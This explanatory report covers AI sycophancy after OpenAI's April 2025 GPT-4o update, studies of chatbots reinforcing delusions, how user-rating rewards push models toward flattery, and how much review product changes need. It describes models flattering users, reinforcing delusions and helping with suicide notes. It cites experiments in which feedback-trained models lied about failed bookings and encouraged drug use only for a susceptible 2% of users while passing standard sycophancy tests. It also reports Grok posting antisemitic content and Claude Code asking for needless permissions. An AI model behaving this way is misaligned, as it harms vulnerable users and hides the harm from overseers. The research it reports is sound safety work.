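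Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 on risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion, and on protective behavior, such as directing the man to outside help. GPT-4o averaged 1.51 for risky behavior and 0.37 for protective behavior, while GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.12 and 2.35. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. The team collected only one answer per model for each combination of message and context, so the exact scores are less reliable than the large gap between the models.

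Nicholls and colleagues used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o as a historical baseline. Their result therefore can't measure what HH added, but it shows that a serious weakness existed eleven months earlier. They rated the May 2024 release's flattery as mild and suggested that later updates may have worsened the weakness's consequences.

The experiment also suggests that a rollback may not correct the model's behavior in existing conversations. GPT-5 had written the model's side of the 116 turns, yet GPT-4o continued in the same way and even adopted the persona GPT-5 had taken on. If a user returned to an old conversation after 29 April 2025, GG would likewise have received HH's answers as context and might have continued in the same way.

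Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran a much larger test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026, and it measured 14 kinds of behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of the simulated chats, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. The 82% is the maximum for a group of older models, so GPT-4o's own rate may have been lower.

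Newer models almost never encouraged suicide explicitly, and GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. But most models still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent, as Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reported.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model wrote its own reply to the user's messages, and an AI judge checked the replies for behavior linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief. The rate was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, about 50% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. So on this measure GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, apart from any effect of the April update. The judge's accuracy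 was about 78% against human annotations.

GPT-4o also accounted for 81% of the chats in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which covers 19 users who came to harm. But it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, so it would likely have a large share even if it were no riskier than other models. The researchers had too little data to compare it with GPT-5.

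### What would establish causation

The effect of the April update is the difference between what happened to users who had HH and what would have happened to them with GG. None of the outside studies could measure that difference, because OpenAI had withdrawn HH long before them. If the company still has the weights, it could give HH, GG and the January version the same long conversations, as Moore and colleagues did with other models. That would show how much the answers differ, but not whether they harmed anyone.

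The best evidence of harm would probably come from the A/B test that OpenAI ran before launch. Because the company assigned users to HH or GG at random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects, so a difference in signs of psychosis, for example, would point to the update. Such signs are rare, so the groups would have to be large. A test with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would need about 112,000 people in each group to detect a 50% increase from a baseline of 0.07% of users, and about 2.4 million to detect a 10% increase. The groups also stopped being comparable once OpenAI released HH to everyone, so the test could reveal only harm that appeared quickly.

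Tracing one person's death or breakdown to HH would take other evidence, starting with logs showing which version wrote each answer. Investigators could then replay the conversation with GG to see whether it would have answered differently. They would also need to know about the person's health and life outside ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI and MIT studied users in the fall of 2024, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But people who are already struggling may also turn to it more.

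In Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, media and technology professor John Wihbey said it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed a particular person. Plaintiffs who argue that GPT-4o was defective from its launch may not need to show which version caused the harm, so the courts could decide these cases without establishing what the April update did.

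## Why user ratings and usage figures favor flattery

OpenAI named thumbs ratings as a likely cause of the April update's flattery, but it has never published how many people rate ChatGPT's answers or which answers they rate. Meta has described a similar system in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which explains how it trained a Llama model on reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot.

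### From a tap to a training signal

Meta AI users could press on an answer and choose a heart, and about one message in a thousand received one. Hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers called "AI bonding", and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. The rated answers were therefore not a random sample of the chatbot's answers, and the people who rated them were probably not typical users either.

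The team collected a million answers and labeled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. An answer that nobody reacted to counted the same as one the user disliked. Because hearts were rare, the team raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the examples, about a hundred times the natural rate. It then trained a separate model on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart.

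That estimate became one of the reward signals. During training, Llama generated four answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team used the best one to update Llama. Users take no part at this stage, but the tastes of the few who leave hearts shape the answers everyone else receives.

Users also rate an answer before they know what it led to. Someone who asks whether to confront a colleague rates the advice before the confrontation, and the colleague never rates it. Lambert had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up and thought people mostly clicked thumbs-down in frustration, but he was not surprised that thumbs-up ratings were correlated with engagement bait. In a chat product, the person who gives a thumbs rating is always the one who wrote the prompt. Lambert quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person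 does both.

### The weight at which flattery wins

Suppose 2,000 users ask for an opinion on a weak business plan. Half get an accurate answer that lists the plan's flaws, and half get a flattering one. The accurate answer receives 10 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, and the flattering answer receives 27 and 3. The other 1,950 users don't rate anything. The rating score, which is the share of ratings that are positive, is 0.5 for the accurate answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. On the primary score, which measures quality in some other way, the accurate answer leads by 0.8 to 0.7.

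With a weight of v on the rating score, as in the earlier example, the flattering answer wins when

0.7 + 0.9v > 0.8 + 0.5v, that is, v > 0.25.

If a model is trained on a primary score plus user ratings multiplied by a weight v, the flattering answer scores higher overall once v exceeds the accurate answer's lead on the primary score divided by the flattering answer's lead in ratings. Suppose the flattering answer leads by 0.4 in ratings. On a math problem, the accurate answer might lead by 0.6 on the primary score, so v would have to exceed 1.5. On a question about someone's marriage, it might lead by only 0.02, so any v above 0.05 would be enough. Personal advice is therefore more vulnerable to flattery than math, even if users like flattery equally in both.

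How far the model then shifts depends on how hard the company trains it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that the direction of the shift depends on the covariance between agreement with the user and reward across the answers the original model would give. To a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing answers receive more reward on average than the others.

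In the simplest case, where every flattering answer gets g more reward than every accurate one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exactly e^(βg), where β measures how strongly training favors reward over keeping the model close to its original behavior. With v = 0.4 in the example, g is 0.06, and a model that starts out flattering 10% of the time would reach 27% at β = 20 and 69% at β = 50. With v = 0.2, g is −0.02, and the same training would reduce flattery.

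Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed behavior in every setup they tried. They propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising, which would be 0.06 in the example. The penalty would not remove the original 10%, and a company using it would still need a way to avoid penalizing the model for agreeing with users who are right.

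### What preference data reward

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

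In a second experiment, the team used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model behind Claude 2, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The model scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored below the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar preference model.

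Counting agreeable answers doesn't separate flattery from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied the grader to three public datasets of human comparisons. The gap below is how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

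| Dataset | Gap over all claims | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to an open website) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. This weakens the claim that people simply prefer agreement. But the second column matters more for a chat product, because its raters are ordinary users choosing what they like and so probably most resemble the Chatbot Arena voters. The gap in Chatbot Arena was also larger for high-stakes claims (16.3%) than for low-stakes ones (7.8%). The comparison doesn't test Schulman's idea directly, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

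Ratings may, however, come too late in training to be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented model families, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The researchers concluded that developers' choice of training data was probably more to blame than people's preferences.

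The study is good evidence about where a model's general level of sycophancy comes from, but a behavioral regression is a change between two versions. A model can learn most of its flattery early and still get noticeably worse when a company adds a new reward. In the preference stage, the study's models also learned from pairs of answers, not from thumbs ratings by a product's own users, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation for the April regression.

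Replacing human raters with AI judges would not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges whose grading rules either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Because the team deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, the result shows that AI judging can increase such agreement, but not how often it does.

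### How people judge a flattering model

Preference datasets record which answers people choose, but not how those answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on these effects. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either sided with the narrator or did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds.

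In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Yet in the live conversations, the sycophantic model left them 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They were as likely to call the sycophantic model objective as the non-sycophantic one, so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

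These percentages probably overstate the appeal of flattery itself. In the live experiment, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may have marked it down for being harsh.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made the test fairer by including a neutral model. They had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said it was easy to talk to and understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

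### Models trained on user feedback

Before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up if the model encouraged them to give in. In another, a booking failed, and users gave worse ratings when the model admitted it. The models learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had gone through.

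Then the team made only 2% of the users in the first setting susceptible to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged only them, giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests were no worse than before training. Mixing safety data into the training data did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations with an AI judge worked better in some settings, but the booking model then switched from lying to talking users out of the trip.

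These simulations show that a model can give good advice to nearly everyone and still harm a small group, and that average scores may not reveal the harm. Because the simulations were designed to reward bad behavior, they can't show how common such behavior is in real products.

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model to be helpful, safe and likely to receive hearts from users. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with users, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. The 0.3 version's tone also became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and both versions trained on hearts scored lower on safety. When the researchers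 pushed the heart reward too far, the model began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

A bubbly tone isn't the same as sycophancy, but on hearts alone Meta would have picked the version with the largest loss in helpfulness.

### The same bias in the A/B test

As the April update showed, an A/B test is a weak second check when it uses the same thumbs ratings as the training reward. Suppose the reward and the test each miss one flattering update in five. Only one in 25 would get past both if their errors were independent, but up to one in five would if both erred for the same reason.

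Across ten versions of Meta's chat model, none trained directly on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues reasonably saw this as a success, since it let them predict users' reactions before release. But if a company also trains on this score, the live test largely repeats a measurement the company has already made. The researchers recommended using the score to decide on releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

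Adding more users to the test doesn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not an error that all the users share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about paid raters. When they work under the same conditions, they can have similar biases, which checking whether they agree with one another won't reveal.

Usage figures such as return visits probably favor flattery too, even though they don't depend on users pressing a rating button. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model. In OpenAI's April test, return visits therefore provided little independent check on the thumbs ratings.

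Averages can also hide the group that matters most. If an update flatters only the 2% of users who respond to flattery, their approval rises and everyone else's stays the same. The average rises slightly, with no sign that anyone was harmed.

### Would long-term satisfaction work better?

After the April update, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The idea is plausible, because some bad advice feels good at first and causes regret later. In the business-plan example, suppose 9 of the 27 people who liked the flattering answer lose money and change their minds. The answer would then have 18 thumbs-ups and 12 thumbs-downs, so its rating score would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The weight needed for flattery to win would rise from 0.25 to 1.

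In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's needs scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while the score for their decisions fell below zero. One chatbot told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

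When the raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real value rose together. Both measures also improved in a study with human participants. But unlike a shopper, who can check a screen's resolution, someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never finds out how staying would have gone, and may remain grateful even if the advice was bad.

The main objection to long-term satisfaction is that it may reward dependence. The most direct evidence is another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the other models. They also felt increasingly understood, though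 the model kept no memory of earlier sessions.

Asking users the same question three weeks later would therefore have favored the flattering model again. Its users became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the difference was small and the measure exploratory. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The study can't show whether flattery keeps people coming back, because the researchers paid participants and gave them a bonus for finishing.

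Evidence on retention is more indirect. Han and colleagues found that when the first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. From a base of 50%, that is an increase to about 52%. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed social chatbot users and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Those who used the chatbots most intensely at the start had higher odds of still using them later (odds ratio 1.97), but using them for companionship did not by itself predict continued use. So retention can reflect heavy use without showing whether that use is good for the person. None of these associations establishes causation.

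Long-term measures could count against a flattering model if enough users tired of the flattery and changed how they used the chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped confiding in the chatbot and kept it only for practical tasks. A simple retention figure would miss many of these users, because a person who now uses ChatGPT only to fix spreadsheets is still an active user.

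It would be better to measure something other than satisfaction with the product. A company could ask users some weeks later whether they regret acting on the advice, or whether they have made up with the person they were arguing with. In the three-week study, asking about users' social lives revealed a downside that the session ratings had missed. Answers to such questions take longer to collect and are harder to interpret than thumbs ratings, and a company that trained on them would again need a separate check. But they don't count a user's attachment to the chatbot as a success in itself.

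### What a thumbs-down can still show

User feedback still has value. Han and colleagues point out that paid raters follow the company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. In their training runs, hearts and helpfulness generally went together, despite the losses at higher weights. Lambert wondered whether the withdrawn GPT-4o update was a far better assistant for most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the users who preferred it were reporting a real improvement.

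Negative ratings are probably more useful than positive ones. According to OpenAI, "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", such as a false answer or an ignored instruction. In Meta's data, users whose first-day share of thumbs-downs was 10 percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of staying. A company that ignored negative ratings would miss reports of faults that its own tests did not cover.

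But users also give a thumbs-down to news they don't want. Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and the simulated travelers marked the chatbot down for admitting that a booking had failed. In the business-plan example, 10 of the 13 thumbs-downs went to the accurate answer. A reviewer who read those conversations could see that the answer was sound and the user was disappointed, but a reward based on the counts would train the model to stop mentioning the plan's flaws.

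## Deciding how much review a change needs

An update that uses a new reward signal clearly needs close review. It is less clear how much review a change needs when it involves no training, such as a shorter reasoning time or an extra line in the system prompt. In 2025 and 2026, several changes of this kind made models from Anthropic, OpenAI, and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, noticeably worse without altering their weights.

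### Three changes to Claude Code

The most detailed account of such a case is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. Claude Code is a programming assistant that reads and edits a user's files over many turns. It runs on Anthropic's models, and the software around them controls what text they receive. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic traced the decline in quality to three changes in that software. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline.

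The earliest change lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting similar to ChatGPT's reasoning-time settings. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high, and some users found the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, so Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

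On 26 March Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can later refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches the processed text of a conversation for a while so that the next message costs less, but after a long pause the cached text is gone. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said that in an extreme case, a user returning to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (word fragments) could spend a significant share of their usage limit on one message.

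Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also stopped the caching from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

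The last change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic released it on 16 April with an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

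Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a post on X by Anthropic's developer account: "The models themselves didn't regress." The weights didn't get worse, but what users received did. All three changes were meant to save time, money or words, so a reviewer who judged them by their purpose would have had little reason to test how well Claude still wrote code.

### Why the complaints looked like random variation

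Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The lower effort setting lasted 34 days, the caching bug 15 and the brevity instruction 4. The first two overlapped for 12 days. Each of the three affected different sessions, so the complaints had no common symptom or starting date.

Averaging across all sessions hides such a fault. In an invented example, 10% of sessions are resumed after more than an hour idle, and the bug raises the complaint rate in those sessions from 5% to 15%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, which could also happen in an ordinary bad week. Looking at resumed sessions separately would show that their complaint rate had tripled.

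Anthropic described resumed sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in recently started sessions. He is a heavy user and may be unusual, but the bug affected most of the work that people like him do.

Anthropic's employees missed the bug partly because many of them used a version meant for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even employees who tried the public version didn't see it. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

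The evaluations detected the drop in performance from lower reasoning effort, but Anthropic judged it small and users did not. They missed the effect of the brevity instruction because the evaluation set was too narrow. Small drops are also hard to detect. If a model passes 70% of independent tasks, a test with the usual 5% significance level needs about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%.

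Some users had better evidence than the company did. Stella Laurenzo, director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed logs from 6,852 sessions and found that Claude had begun to edit files without first reading enough of the code. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* (2026) reports that a script for detecting when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission found no cases in early March and then about ten a day. Laurenzo linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning, but Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. She seems to have been right that Claude Code had got worse but wrong about the cause, which is hard to identify from outside the company.

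Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the exact public version, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would also keep testing the effect of individual lines, and apply changes meant for one model only to that model. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it promised more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before wider release.

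Anthropic also improved its automated code reviewer. When given the faulty code and the code it depended on, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one known bug and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

The promise about intelligence depends on someone recognizing in advance that a change might reduce it. The people who made the caching change thought they were deleting text that the model could do without. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code's code, and that Anthropic maintained that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. An engineer's sense that an edit is harmless is less reliable under those conditions.

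### What carries over to chat

Chat products have the same adjustable parts, including reasoning time, instructions about length, and rules for what the model sees of earlier messages. Chat users also return to old conversations and probably leave most defaults alone too. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* noted that when users think a model has gotten worse, the cause is often a change in the surrounding software or infrastructure.

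Faults are probably harder to notice in chat than in programming. Bad code often fails when someone runs it, so a programmer like Laurenzo can count the failures, but a person who gets worse advice about a marriage has nothing comparable to count. The possible harm is also different, since a programmer mostly loses time and money, while a chat user may be in distress. The 3% figure doesn't carry over to chat, because an instruction that hurts programming may not harm small talk.

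OpenAI made a similar mistake in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026, when its planned cuts to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time also shortened Extended, the setting for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. It restored Extended on 4 February and listed the January cuts in its release notes under that date, so people who had chosen Extended in January could not have learned from the notes at the time that the model was spending less time reasoning.

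OpenAI could presumably have restored the setting within minutes if it had noticed the error. An automated comparison of every setting before and after the change would have shown that Extended had been altered by mistake.

### Grok's system prompt in May and July 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, a bot that replies publicly on X when users tag it, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then produced answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the person had bypassed xAI's code review for prompt changes and that the company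 promised more checks on employees' access to the prompt. The answers stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

The May incident was a failure of access control. The edit received no review, so a better way of deciding how much review a change needs would not have prevented it.

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI openly edited Grok's published prompt, telling the bot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared the bot's input. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, and xAI switched it off about 16 hours after the code update.

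xAI blamed the code, which had added a set of discarded instructions to Grok's input, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, lists 11 added lines. xAI removed lines experimentally and found three responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to go along with it.

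The effect of an instruction is hard to predict from its wording alone because it depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and the conversation. GPT-4o's old system prompt asked the model to match the user's tone, but OpenAI said that line had not caused the flattery of April 2025.

xAI never called the July code update unauthorized. It said that it normally tests each new model alone and then tests the complete bot, with its special prompt, against the kinds of users found on X. But it did not say whether the code update had gone through those tests. Nor did it discuss the approved edit of the holiday weekend, whose wording resembles one of the three lines, so an outsider can't tell how much that edit contributed. xAI replaced the model with Grok 4 on 9 July. By 15 July it had changed the prompt again, because Grok 4 had been looking up Elon Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought,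 according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). That makes four changes in less than two weeks.

### Five questions for sorting changes

In all these cases, the number of edited lines and the author's intention were poor guides to the change's effect. A company can do better by asking questions it can mostly answer before it knows what the change will do. The thresholds below are judgments, and another company might reasonably set different ones.

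| | Light review | Standard review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reached before the next check | Up to 1% | Up to 10% | More than 10% |
| Vulnerability of those users | Little effect on personal or health conversations | May affect advice that people act on | Directly affects people in distress or minors |
| Reversibility | Within an hour, leaving nothing behind | Within about a day | Slower, or with lasting traces such as stored memories |
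| Training signal | No training | Retraining with familiar signals | A new signal, or a much larger weight on an old one |
| Other recent changes | None that affects the same behavior | One that does | Several, or complaints that nobody has explained |

The highest rating determines the level of review, because an average would let four low ratings offset one high rating. For instance, the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in the April 2025 update would have required a full review regardless of the other ratings.

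The company can lower the first rating by releasing the change to fewer people at first. That gives teams a reason to begin small, since a change that goes straight to everyone needs a full review. But one percent of a billion weekly users is still 10 million people, and OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implies that about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A small first release therefore can't make up for a high rating on vulnerability.

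Reversibility depends on how soon the company would notice a fault and how quickly it could undo it. The Extended setting was easy to restore, but it stayed wrong for 25 days. If no existing measure would reveal a fault within a day or so, the rating should go up a level. Some effects also persist after a rollback. If an update writes false or flattering notes into users' stored memories, those notes remain unless the company finds and deletes them.

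The company's engineers can answer the question about training, because they will know whether it is rewarding something new. They may find it harder to list the other recent changes, because different teams make them. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. ChatGPT's six changes between 10 January and 10 February 2026, for example, form 15 pairs. Testing every pair would take too long, so reviewers have to test the complete product as users will receive it.

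A change needs a full review when there are unexplained complaints, because something may already be wrong. Anthropic shipped its brevity instruction while it was still investigating why Claude Code had got worse. Even if the instruction had done no harm, it would have made the investigation harder.

A light review would have two parts. In the first, software would run a fixed set of conversations, including some resumed after a long pause, and compare everything the model receives before and after the change. Reviewers would then have to explain every difference. Done properly, this comparison should have revealed Grok's 11 extra lines, the missing reasoning in Claude Code and the shorter Extended setting. It would not have helped with the brevity instruction, which Anthropic added on purpose, so the second part would be a short test of the model's behavior that includes some conversations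 unrelated to the edit.

In a standard review, the company would also run a broad offline evaluation, remove each new prompt line in turn to measure its effect, and give expert testers time to talk to the model. In a full review, it would also simulate long conversations with vulnerable users, compare versions that each leave out one of the changes, and run a live experiment that doesn't depend on the measures used as training rewards.

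### Five changes, sorted

The ratings below assume that each change would have gone to no more than 1% of users at first. They are based on what was known when the company made the change.

| Change | What decides the rating | Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o told to call the image generator when a user wants a picture (12 May 2025) | Nothing above the lowest level | Light |
| o4-mini updated to improve the length of its answers (June 2025) | Retraining, presumably with familiar signals | Standard |
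| Less reasoning time for GPT-5.2 Thinking (10 January 2026) | Advice may become less accurate | Standard |
| More conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant (22 January 2026) | Users in distress | Full |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle Claude Code sessions (26 March 2026) | Unexplained complaints | Full |

The image instruction applies to every conversation, so even the light review needs to sample some in which nobody wants a picture. The o4-mini update shows the limits of sorting changes by how much review they need. We can't say whether a standard review would have caught the problem unless we know what content the monitoring flagged.

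The personality change rates highly, even though OpenAI only edited a prompt and allowed users to choose another style, because Instant models were by then handling many conversations that showed acute distress. A warmer, more adaptable tone could affect those conversations more than any others. There is no public sign that this edit did harm. Changes have to be rated before their effects are known, so some time may be wasted on full reviews of harmless ones.

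The caching change would have received only a light review if Anthropic had made it in a quiet month. The comparison of inputs could still have caught the bug if the fixed conversations had included a long pause followed by several more turns. The five questions are based on these same incidents, so sensible results here are only weak evidence that the questions work. A better test would be to rate the next year's changes in advance and see which ones cause trouble.

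### If no launch is small

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this is an argument against sorting changes by how much review they need. If companies can't tell which changes will matter, they will sometimes review a harmful one too lightly. The people who made the Claude Code changes had considered them with some care and still misjudged them.

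OpenAI drew a narrower conclusion and, in its next sentence, promised to try to tell users about even subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how they interact with ChatGPT. A company can announce every change without reviewing them all equally. The five questions also don't require anyone to predict that a change will be harmless. An engineer can know that a reward is new, or that complaints remain unexplained, without knowing what the model will do. The question about vulnerable users involves some prediction, so when reviewers disagree they should use the higher rating.

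Fully reviewing every change would also take more time than a company has. Suppose one team reviews changes one at a time, and a full review takes ten working days, a standard one three days and a light one half a day. The broader count of ChatGPT changes from January to October 2026 was 23 in 292 days, or about 209 working days. Full reviews of all 23 would take 230 working days. If 12 were light, 7 standard and 4 full, the reviews would take 67 working days, leaving time to review candidates that never reach the public.

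Requiring a long review for every release gives teams a reason to save up their changes and release them together, which makes interactions between changes more likely and the causes of regressions harder to trace. Teams may also be tempted to skip the review, and the Grok incident of May 2025 showed that some edits can reach users that way. Hiring more reviewers would not solve these problems. The light review therefore has to be quick, and nobody should be able to change the production prompt or settings without it.

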